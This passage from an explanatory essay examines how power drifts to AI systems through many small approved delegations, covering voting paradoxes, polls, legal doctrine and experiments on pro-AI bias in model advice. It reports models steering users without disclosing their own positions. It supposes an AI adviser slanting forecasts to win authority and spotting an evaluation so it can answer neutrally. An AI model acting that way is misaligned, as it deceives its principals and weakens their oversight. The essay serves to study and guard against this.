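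Kahn concluded that a hundred people making small choices can bring about a large result that the same hundred would have voted down. He suggested asking residents how much they would have pledged to spend each year on prepaid tickets to keep the railway line. If they would have pledged more than they actually spent on fares, then the fares reflected only part of what the line was worth to them. Kahn thought they would have, though he relied on his own feelings. Even then, closing the line may have been right, because the pledges might not have covered the cost of the trains.

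A family that lets an AI system prepare its tax return is in a similar position. It assumes it could go back to a human accountant next year. But if enough families do the same, few people will train as accountants, and that option will disappear without anyone having decided to remove it.

### Ten firms that each gain

Suppose ten firms can each replace their junior engineers with AI systems. A firm that does so gains 3, but the industry then trains fewer engineers, which costs the ten firms 5 in total, split equally. The firm's own share is 0.5, so it comes out 2.5 ahead by going first.

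| Firms that delegate | Each firm that delegates | Each firm that does not | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

However many firms have already delegated, the next one gains 2.5 by delegating too. Even the tenth goes from −4.5 to −2. But once all ten have delegated, each is 2 worse off than at the start. This happens even if the firms are not rivals, and competitive pressure would make it worse.

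Each board had the right to decide how to staff its own firm, but nine tenths of the harm from its decision fell on the other nine firms, which had no say in it. If the ten boards had voted on whether to let one firm delegate, nine would have voted against it, and all ten would have voted against letting every firm delegate.

The result depends on the figures. If the industry lost 2 from each delegation instead of 5, every firm would end up 1 better off. People never voted on the spread of electricity or the internet as a whole either, and most are glad to have both.

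### Three votes that pass

A parliament can also approve a set of delegations that nobody wanted as a whole. Suppose it has three equal blocs and votes separately on delegating tax, energy and defence to AI systems.

| Bloc | Tax | Energy | Defence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Nobody in favour |

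The blocs might still prefer all three delegations to none. If a bloc gains 1 from each of the two delegations it wants and loses 1 from the other, the full package leaves it 1 better off. If it loses 3 from the unwanted delegation, perhaps because people would no longer run anything important themselves, the package leaves it 1 worse off. All three blocs would then vote against the package, even though each delegation passed when voted on separately.

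They could avoid this by keeping track of the total. Suppose each bloc thinks that delegating all three functions is worse than delegating any two. If tax and energy have already been delegated, blocs B and C will oppose delegating defence, although they would have liked it on its own. But this works only if the same people make all three decisions and know about the earlier ones. In most countries, different ministries and committees would make these decisions years apart.

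Real votes sometimes follow this pattern. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that a winning combination can be the one with the fewest supporters. When Los Angeles County voted on 28 statewide propositions in 1990, none of its roughly 1.8 million voters chose the combination that won there. That is unsurprising with over 268 million possible combinations, but the paper also gives a stronger example with only three environmental proposals. Fewer than 6% of voters supported the winning combination, while 26% voted for all three proposals and 25% against all three. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18% of members voted for both.

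List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explained why a better voting rule would not simply remove the problem. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. A majority accepts each of three claims: that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three reject the sacrifice even though the group has accepted every reason for it.

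List and Pettit proved that no method of combining opinions can always avoid such contradictions if it meets three conditions. It must work for any set of individually consistent opinions, count everyone equally, and treat every proposition in the same way. It must also give an answer on every question. A group has to relax at least one of these demands, and some ways of doing so suit delegation better than others:

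- **Agreement on what is riskiest.** If all the blocs consider tax the safest function to delegate and defence the most dangerous, they differ only in how far they would go. Majority voting then produces the middle bloc's preferred package.
- **A higher threshold.** With *k* propositions, the group accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects any given proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and they cannot contradict one another. For three functions and the package as a whole, the threshold is three quarters, and none of the delegations would pass. For ten functions and the package, it is about 91%, which would stop almost everything.
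- **Priority for some questions.** The parliament could decide first how much to delegate in total, then choose functions within that limit.

### What would count as collective sanction

Collective sanction means that a body entitled to speak for the people affected has approved the overall transfer of power. Leaders of AI companies have publicly rejected such a transfer while their companies automate more and more work. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is clear for a single product but less clear at the tax agency, where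 everything the system did was a task and the tasks together amounted to much of the government's work.

Silence is the easiest kind of approval to obtain. John Locke argued that people who enjoy the benefits of a government tacitly consent to it, and no society could hold a vote on every change. David Hume replied that this was like telling a man carried onto a ship in his sleep that he consented to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Silence is some evidence of consent if people know what is happening, can object without great hardship, and would change something by objecting. A person who no longer has any way to reach a human official has little chance to object.

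Customers' choices are stronger evidence of what people want, because people spend their own money and can change their minds. The main objection is Kahn's argument. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* restates it in terms of size, arguing that markets offer people small decisions and only governments can offer big ones, though lobbying and lack of foresight often stop governments from doing so. Rich customers also have more influence than poor ones, and someone who refuses to use an AI bank may still live under rules that AI systems wrote.

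An elected legislature is a much better candidate because it can consider the whole transfer, hear objections, amend the plan and repeal it later. But legislators mostly vote on one bill at a time, as the three blocs did. Voters also elect them for many reasons, so a majority in the legislature may not reflect public opinion on AI.

Voters can approve a whole arrangement in a referendum, but one vote cannot settle the question for good. Britain joined the European Communities in 1973, and two thirds of voters approved its membership in a 1975 referendum. Parliament then accepted a series of treaties that gave European institutions more power. Voters had no further referendum on membership until 2016, when 52% chose to leave. Critics of the Union say that nobody had approved this transfer of power as a whole. Its defenders answer that elected governments agreed to every treaty and that voters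 could have replaced those governments. A similar dispute about AI would be harder to settle if it were no longer practical to take back the power that people had delegated.

Even a fair national vote leaves out people abroad. If one country automates its missile forces, its neighbours bear part of the risk, much as the other nine firms bore most of the cost. An agreement between states would give those neighbours a say, but some of the governments signing it would never have faced a free election. Requiring every state to agree could also let a single state block a good plan, or make a bad treaty almost impossible to change.

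Future generations cannot take part in any of these procedures. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind the next, and that laws should lapse after 19 years. Refusing to delegate power to AI systems also affects people not yet born, for example if it delays a cure. Present voters can at least leave future generations a choice by keeping the transfer revocable. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but cannot overrule them.

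The best available form of collective approval is probably a legislative vote on all the delegated authority taken together, repeated while withdrawing it is still practical, with an international agreement where the effects cross borders. None of the tax agency's approvals came close to that.

### What the public wants

Polls can reveal opposition that people have not voiced, though they are not a form of approval. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) asked 2,505 US adults how much of a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Sixty per cent said none at all, 23% a small role and 4% a big role, while 13% were not sure. Seventy per cent of the same people accepted a big or small role for AI in "searching for fraud in government benefits claims". At least 30% of respondents must therefore have accepted AI in fraud searches but rejected any role for it in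 governing.

Those people may have been consistent, since a system can search for fraud while officials decide what to do about it. But an agency could cite their approval of the search when it took its first step, long before the system decided anything.

Pew also asked its full sample of 5,023 adults whether AI would "ever get to a point where you would trust it" with important decisions for them. Only 13% said yes, the same as in August 2024. The share who said no fell from 63% to 54%, and more people were unsure.

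A survey of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, found that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans, but 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). AI companies would have even more trouble claiming to speak for the public, because 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

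These answers are good evidence that most Americans do not want AI systems to govern them. They are weaker evidence of Americans' views on authorised delegation, because "human control" could include a director who signs whatever the system produces. The polls also cover only one country.

### Remedies that look at the total

The simplest remedy is to tell decision-makers, before each vote, how much has already been delegated. Environmental law offers a model in the European Union, where the assessment of a large project must consider its effects together with those of other projects. Such rules address the kind of loss that the ecologist William Odum described in 1982, when he applied Kahn's argument to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which had lost almost half their marshes in 20 years through hundreds of small conversions. An assessment of an AI system could similarly list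 the functions that an institution had already delegated and the people who could still perform them.

A cap goes further by limiting the total. Since the 1990s, Sweden's parliament has decided total public spending and the amount for each broad area before it debates the details, so nobody can win more money for one programme without taking it from another. The US debt limit is a less encouraging example, because Congress has raised or altered it more than 70 times since 1960. Authority is also harder to count than money. And a cap does not settle which functions to delegate. If the three blocs agreed on a limit of two, each would favour a different pair. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, by Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, proves that, with many issues, it is computationally hard even to determine whether any package would beat every other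 in a direct vote.

Sunset clauses make a delegation end on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so its supporters have to win approval again. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date. Each deadline forced Congress to debate the provisions, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020.

Britain has used periodic renewal for much longer. Since 1689 its peacetime army has depended on Parliament's consent. Parliament now passes a new Armed Forces Act every five years and votes in each year between to keep it in force. Nobody expects it to refuse, because the country could not do without armed forces. Renewing an AI system's authority could become a similar formality if the vote came too late. In the earlier example, withdrawal stopped being worthwhile during the tax agency's sixth year, so a vote after five years would still offer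 a real choice, unlike one after ten.

Renewal also requires a body that is independent of the power it reviews. In March 1933 the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, let Hitler's government make laws for four years. The Nazi party had selected the members of the parliament that extended the arrangement in 1937 and 1939.

A citizens' assembly could examine all the authority delegated to AI systems without having to defend each approval. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them months to hear evidence, and ask for recommendations. Ireland convened 99 citizens and a judge in 2016. They recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 people proposed a new electoral system, which 58% of voters supported in 2005, but the government required 60%.

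Such an assembly has no authority of its own, and whoever chooses its question and experts can influence the answer. But its members would have time to examine the combined effect of the separate delegations, and organisers could instruct them to consider the interests of foreigners and future generations. The assembly would be most useful before a renewal vote, when a legislature could act on its advice.

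## When AI systems advise giving AI systems more authority

A legislature or citizens' assembly that reviewed the authority of AI systems would need advice, and much of it might come from AI systems. In the fourth step of the tax agency example, the minister agreed to fewer assessors and more computing capacity because the system's forecast supported the change. The system had only answered a question, but afterwards it did a larger share of the agency's work.

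AI systems can therefore gain power through advice without failing any check on permissions. If an AI adviser recommends that its principal give AI systems more authority, and the principal has the right to agree and does so, nobody has broken a rule. The system that gains authority may not be the one that gave the advice. For example, a minister might ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to automate a court, and a different company might supply the court's software.

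A principal can reject bad advice only after recognising it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a machine may supply the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation, leaving a nominal supervisor to endorse the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that people making AI-assisted decisions show automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

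### Four explanations for the same advice

Suppose an AI adviser tells the agency's director to let the system decide appeals as well. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The advice is right. The system would decide appeals faster and more accurately than the officers do.
- The adviser's training data favours AI. The adviser learned from a great deal of enthusiastic writing about AI and overestimates what AI can do.
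- The developer trained the adviser to please or to sell. It may repeat what the director already thinks, or favour its developer's products.
- The adviser wants influence, for itself or for AI systems generally.

The director would receive the same memo in all four cases, but should respond differently depending on the explanation. Good advice is worth taking, and developers can try to correct a bias that comes from training data. If an adviser knowingly slants its advice to gain power, its other work is suspect too. The explanations can overlap, since honest advice may already bring an adviser the influence it wants.

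### What the experiments found

AI systems that choose between texts tend to prefer those written by AI systems. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a description written by a person and others written by five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, and saw each pair of descriptions in both orders.

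When GPT-4 wrote the AI description, the models chose it for 89% of products, while human judges chose it for 36%. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%), and it disappeared for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. The human figures come from only 13 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if an AI adviser had to choose between a supplier's AI-written bid and a plan the agency's officers wrote, this preference could sway a close decision.

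The models do not seem to have favoured their own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would very probably have detected a preference of five points, but could have missed one of two or three. This is weak evidence against the idea that each model was promoting itself, but a shared taste could still benefit AI systems as a group.

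*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested a choice that is closer to deciding who should do a job than choosing a product is. The researchers showed eight models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, on subjects such as heart disease and repeat offending, and asked each model to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The researchers swapped which of them was human, so a model that always bet on the better predictor would have chosen the algorithm half of the time. On repeat offending, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time. Yet when asked directly, the same models rated human experts as more trustworthy.

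Those results date from mid-2024, and later models did much better. Bo and colleagues' regression implies that, on a typical task, the larger models of 2024 backed the better predictor 97% of the time when it was the algorithm but only 68% when it was the human. In January 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The corresponding figures were above 99% when the algorithm was better and about 96% when the human was, and the remaining bias towards algorithms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

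However, it is easy to choose between a predictor that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 50%. The newer models may simply have become better at counting correct answers, and a bias that affects only close decisions would barely show up. Their stated opinions had also shifted. On average they rated humans and algorithms as about equally trustworthy, but they rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict.

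Models from 2026 still overvalue AI in other ways. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for the five best options in investment, study, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. That could be sound advice, and the questions encouraged fashionable answers by asking what was best or most promising at the moment.

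Salaries provide a better test because the researchers could check the answers. They used US government records to match 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 similar jobs outside AI. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the non-AI salaries by 3.5%. In 495 of the pairs, the researchers also swapped the job titles and left the location, industry and other details unchanged. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many people graduate from AI courses, relative to similar computing courses, and all 11 showed both biases.

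The title swap makes it hard to argue that the models were simply right about AI. Trabelsi and colleagues suggested several causes, including enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data, instructions that tell models they are AI assistants, and training that rewards agreeable answers, but did not test which was responsible. An inflated salary estimate also does not show that a model would recommend giving AI systems more authority.

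In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's own position affects its advice. They first made six models pick a side on each of 220 contested questions. In separate conversations, a user leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through. When the user disagreed with the model's position, 46% of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed. Of all the replies that criticised the user's view, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Two other AI models classified the replies, and the researchers did not check these labels against human ones.

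The six models behaved quite differently. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, GPT-5.6 Terra in 9% and Muse Glimmer 30B in none. On public policy, Grok 4.6 argued hardest for its own position, while GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly argued for whatever the user already believed. Those three would probably encourage a director inclined to delegate, whatever their own positions.

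Twenty of the questions concerned trust in AI, such as whether to believe an AI or a confident friend when they disagree. But the study measured how strongly models' positions affected their advice, not whether those positions favoured AI. None of these experiments asked models whether an institution should give an AI system more authority in cases with a known right answer. The evidence is good that models overvalue AI in some settings and steer users without saying so, but the claim that they steer institutions towards delegation is still an inference.

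### What developers' rules forbid

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. The credited authors include "several Claude models", so AI systems helped to write rules about AI systems' power, with the company's approval.

Some of these rules concern open attempts to take power. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. The constitution gives its highest priority to safety, which Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* summarised as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". This includes not seeking or keeping power in unauthorised ways. A transfer of power that the director approves is authorised,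 so this rule does not forbid advice that leads to it.

Other parts of the constitution go further. Claude must not manipulate its principals, and it should be open about its motives and reasoning and willing to refuse power it should not have. The constitution also calls for extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. A Claude model would break these rules if it slanted a forecast to gain authority, but usually not if it honestly recommended more authority for AI. It might still have to refuse some kinds of power that its principal offered.

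OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins its strictest principles by stating that "human safety and human rights are paramount" to the company's mission, and adds that humanity should control how AI is used. It forbids models to pursue goals of their own, such as gathering resources or earning revenue for OpenAI, or to steer users towards the model's agenda. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits to designing its models' behaviour to benefit users, not to raise revenue.

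These rules cover persuasion better than a ban on unauthorised power does, because an adviser with a hidden agenda breaks them even if its principal approves the result. But a model that overvalues AI because of its training data may have no agenda. OpenAI's commitment to objectivity applies to that error in principle, though the company would have to measure it before correcting it.

Neither company prohibits a model from gaining power through honest persuasion and approval. A complete ban would be hard to defend, since AI advisers would have to withhold good advice whenever AI was the better option. Both documents describe how models are meant to behave, but Pradhan and colleagues' findings on undisclosed opinions suggest that models do not always behave as intended.

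### A matched-decision test

A fair test would offer an adviser two options that are about equally good and change only which one is AI. Suppose the tax agency has to choose who decides appeals. Option X gets 4% of cases wrong and takes ten days, while option Y gets 5% wrong and takes six. In half the trials, X is an AI system and Y is a team of officers, and in the other half they swap. Researchers would write both descriptions in the same style, because models prefer AI-written text, and vary the order of the options, because some models tend to choose whichever comes first.

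Let p be the share of trials in which the adviser recommends the AI system when it has record X, and q the share when it has record Y. The adviser's bias towards AI is then

(p + q)/2 − 1/2.

An adviser that chooses mostly on accuracy might pick X 90% of the time, whoever it is attributed to. Then p is 90%, q is 10% and the bias is zero. If p is 95% and q is 35%, the bias is 15 percentage points. The swap cancels out the adviser's preference for one record over the other, so the options need to be close but not exactly equal. If one option is far better, the label makes little difference to the choice.

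When the options are this close in quality, a consistent preference for the AI system must have some other cause. Researchers could then vary other details to tell the possible causes apart.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data favours AI | Whether the text calls the same software "AI" | The word alone attracts recommendations |
| Training to please | Which option the user prefers | The advice follows the user |
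| Training to sell | Which company makes the AI system | The adviser favours its own developer's product |
| Desire for influence | How much lasting authority AI systems would gain | The bias grows with the authority on offer |

The label can carry relevant information, which complicates the test. Officers can explain their decisions in person, for example, while an AI system may repeat one mistake in thousands of cases. If delegation would be hard to reverse, a sensible adviser might choose people over AI systems with equal records. A principal should therefore not always want a score of zero, which means that the label made no difference. Researchers can include such facts in both descriptions, but they cannot include every relevant fact.

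An adviser that wanted influence might also recognise the test and give balanced answers, so a good result is strong evidence only if the test is likely to catch such a system.

### Why a neutral adviser may often recommend AI

A high rate of recommending AI is not by itself evidence of bias. Suppose an agency faces 100 decisions. AI is better in 70, people are better in 20, and 10 are ties. An adviser that always identifies the better option and splits the ties evenly will recommend AI 75 times. An adviser that gives every tie to AI will recommend it 80 times. Someone who saw only the totals could hardly tell the two advisers apart, but a matched test, which consists entirely of close decisions, would show a large difference.

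Even neutral advice can shift power to AI systems if people review only the functions they haven't yet delegated. Suppose the agency reviews a function every year while people perform it, but stops once an AI system takes over. The two options are always equally good, the adviser recommends AI half the time, and the director always agrees. After five years, the chance that people still perform the function is about 3%. If the agency reviewed delegated functions just as often, and was equally willing to take them back, the chance would be 50%.

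An accurate adviser with no pro-AI bias may still answer too narrow a question. In the earlier example of ten firms, an adviser that considered only its client's interests would correctly tell each firm to replace its junior engineers, and all ten would end up worse off.

### Possible remedies

Institutions already have rules for people with conflicts of interest. Company directors commonly have to declare a personal interest in a contract, and judges may not hear cases in which they are a party. The tax agency could similarly seek advice from someone with nothing to gain.

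A rival developer's model would have no reason to promote the agency's current supplier, but it might still be biased towards AI. The models in Laurito and colleagues' experiments all tended to choose AI-written text, and all 11 models in the salary study overvalued AI jobs. Human experts have interests too. An assessor may fear for her job, and a consultant may earn more from automation projects. Either might also ask an AI system for help with the report.

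Pradhan and colleagues argued that models should disclose when their own position affects their advice. They thought this feasible because, in three models whose internal workings they could examine, they could detect the model's position before it began its reply. But they cited research in which warnings about AI systems that flatter users changed what people thought of the systems without reliably reducing the systems' influence. A director would probably learn more from the adviser's score on a matched test than from a general warning.

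Developers could instead try to remove the model's position from its advice. Pradhan and colleagues altered the internal activity of the three models to do this, and the change reversed the advice of two of them. At full strength, it also garbled about half of one model's replies. The method has a more basic problem. When the researchers applied the change only to conversations in which the model disagreed with the user, the replies moved towards the user's view. An adviser altered in this way might no longer promote its own position, but it could encourage a director who was already too keen to delegate.

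The agency could refuse all AI advice about the authority of AI systems. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude advice to give AI less authority. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and provide expertise that people could not otherwise get. The ban would also be hard to define. The finance ministry asked for a forecast to help set a budget and never asked whether the tax system should have more power. If the ban covered only explicit recommendations, the adviser could still influence the decision through the facts and alternatives it presented.

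An easier option is to ask for arguments instead of advice. All six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study could argue either side of a question at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own position. The director could therefore ask for the best case for letting the system decide appeals and the best case against it. This could make a bad option look as respectable as a good one, so someone who understood appeals well enough to spot a weak argument would still have to judge between them. The agency would have fewer such people if it had followed the forecast and cut its assessors.

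## What the law forbids handing to machines

Since developers' rules let an AI system gain power through honest advice, a firm limit would have to come from law. Hardly any laws mention AI gaining power this way. Most of the relevant rules are either old ones about which official may use a public power or recent ones about computers making decisions about individuals.

### Who may exercise a public power

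When a legislature gives a power to a particular official, that official normally has to exercise it personally. If a statute lets the head of a tax agency cancel penalties, she cannot leave the job to a friend, even a sensible one. Legislators chose her, and they need to know whom to hold responsible.

Ministers could not work under a strict version of this rule. During the Second World War, a British official requisitioned a factory from a food company, Carltona, which complained that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that the official's decision counted as the minister's own. The court's practical reason, quoted by Illingworth in an essay for the Bar Council, was that public business could not otherwise be carried on. The court added that ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials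 do.

The principle has limits. Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) describes the case of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, whom the British government detained without trial in the 1970s. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the detention was unlawful because the Secretary of State had not personally authorised it. Governments have since tried to reverse the ruling through legislation.

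The practical reason behind *Carltona* applies well to an AI system, since the tax agency cannot assess several million returns by hand. The other reason fits less well. A minister can question and discipline an official and take her advice about what went wrong, and the official can object to an instruction she doubts. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, told government lawyers in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) that nobody can assume the principle covers automated systems. A statutory power to delegate to another person does not necessarily include a power to delegate to a machine. Illingworth thought government use of AI might make the doctrine irrelevant.

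Sales saw little legal difficulty if an official uses AI as an aid and actively decides each case, but considerable doubt about whether officials may only supervise the system or leave it to run alone. He also raised the rule against "fettering" discretion, which requires an official who has a choice to be willing to depart from a general policy when a case calls for it. A system that applies the same model to everyone may be unable to do that, so courts might allow it only to flag cases for an official's attention. But courts also increasingly value consistency, which computers are good at.

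A legislature can remove most of these doubts by statute, and tax authorities have been among the first to benefit. After some British tribunal judges cancelled automated penalties because no identifiable officer had imposed them, Parliament passed a law in 2020 allowing the tax authority to use a computer for such tasks, and backdated it. Germany has allowed fully automated tax assessments since 2017, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

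### Whether a decision needs a human mind

An Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest. He asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template and, without reading the result, sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later demanded most of the interest, saying it had never decided to cancel it.

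In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They accepted that the letter, read naturally, said the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had not reached a conclusion, so the letter did not express a decision. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

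The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the majority's idea of a decision might soon be "an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk, and an Australian statute on business names expressly treats a computer's decision as an agency's. Kerr also objected that an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its officer had something else in mind. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted it.

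Under the majority's rule, a decision that nobody has thought about would not count. In this case the rule helped the agency and hurt the citizen, although it might seem to be a barrier to government by machine. An agency that relied on AI could keep the decisions it liked and disown the others, at least until a legislature gave the computer's output legal force. The majority also said that their account of a decision might not apply to every legal issue, so it is uncertain how other courts would treat an AI system that officials had intended to decide cases.

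In American law, an official who decides a case must consider the evidence, but opponents can seldom investigate whether he did. In 1936, in a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", so the Secretary of Agriculture had to consider the evidence himself. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record.

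### Private advisers and easy approval

US law also limits how far the government can hand its powers to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which boards of coal companies only proposed prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

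The Court applied the distinction again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit forecasts the fund's costs each quarter, and the FCC uses the forecasts to set the telecoms companies' contributions. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the forecasts.

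The Court answered that it was enough that the forecasts could take effect only with the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It pointed out that a high approval rate is hard to interpret. The FCC might have been paying no attention, it might have settled disagreements informally before the company published its forecasts, or the task might have been too narrow to leave much to dispute.

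The Court was not considering AI, and a judge might treat an agency's own software as a tool instead of a private body. But the Court's reasoning would help the tax agency defend its use of the system. Its officers sign nearly all the system's drafts unchanged, and the system's forecasts reach the minister as advice. If formal approval is enough, both arrangements are safe from this kind of challenge, even if the system holds almost all the real authority. Under other American rules, courts can still set aside an agency's decision if the agency fails to give adequate reasons.

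The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's further argument that two lawful delegations, from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company, could together be unlawful. In an earlier case, it had struck down two layers of job protection for officials because both restricted the president's power to dismiss them, and together they left him with almost none. It found no such link between the two delegations in the FCC case. Someone challenging a series of transfers to AI would therefore have to show that they all weakened the same power of control.

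In theory, the law limits how much power Congress can delegate in total. In a separate opinion, Justice Kavanaugh quoted Antonin Scalia's remark that members of Congress could not "vote all power to the President and adjourn *sine die*", meaning indefinitely. But Congress satisfies the usual test if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses the power. Only two statutes have failed this test, both in 1935.

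### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

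If "solely" were read narrowly, a company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The EU Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores automatically, while banks decided whether to lend. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and the agency replied, in effect, that the bank had made the decision.

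The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority, but the judges located the decision where the real authority was. The ruling would cover a tax officer who signed whatever the system proposed, but it is unclear how often a person must disagree with a system to show that she does not draw strongly on it.

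In 2025 the Court considered what explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had led to that result. A formula or an algorithm would not be enough. If the agency claimed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

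In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later welcomed an early compromise draft from which the member states had removed the change. But a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the same governments, restored part of it and would let companies automate a decision that a contract required even if a person could have made it.

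The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explained that talks on the final text have to wait until the European Parliament has its own position. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as plans. The original Article 22 therefore still applies. If adopted, the change on contracts would matter more to banks and employers than to a tax agency, which would normally rely on a statute.

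Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a separate omnibus on AI postponed them. The omnibus received its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Routine tax assessment is not a listed use, and under the Act's preamble,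 systems that tax authorities use for administrative work should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The tax agency could therefore probably ignore Article 14, even though its system decides what millions of people owe.

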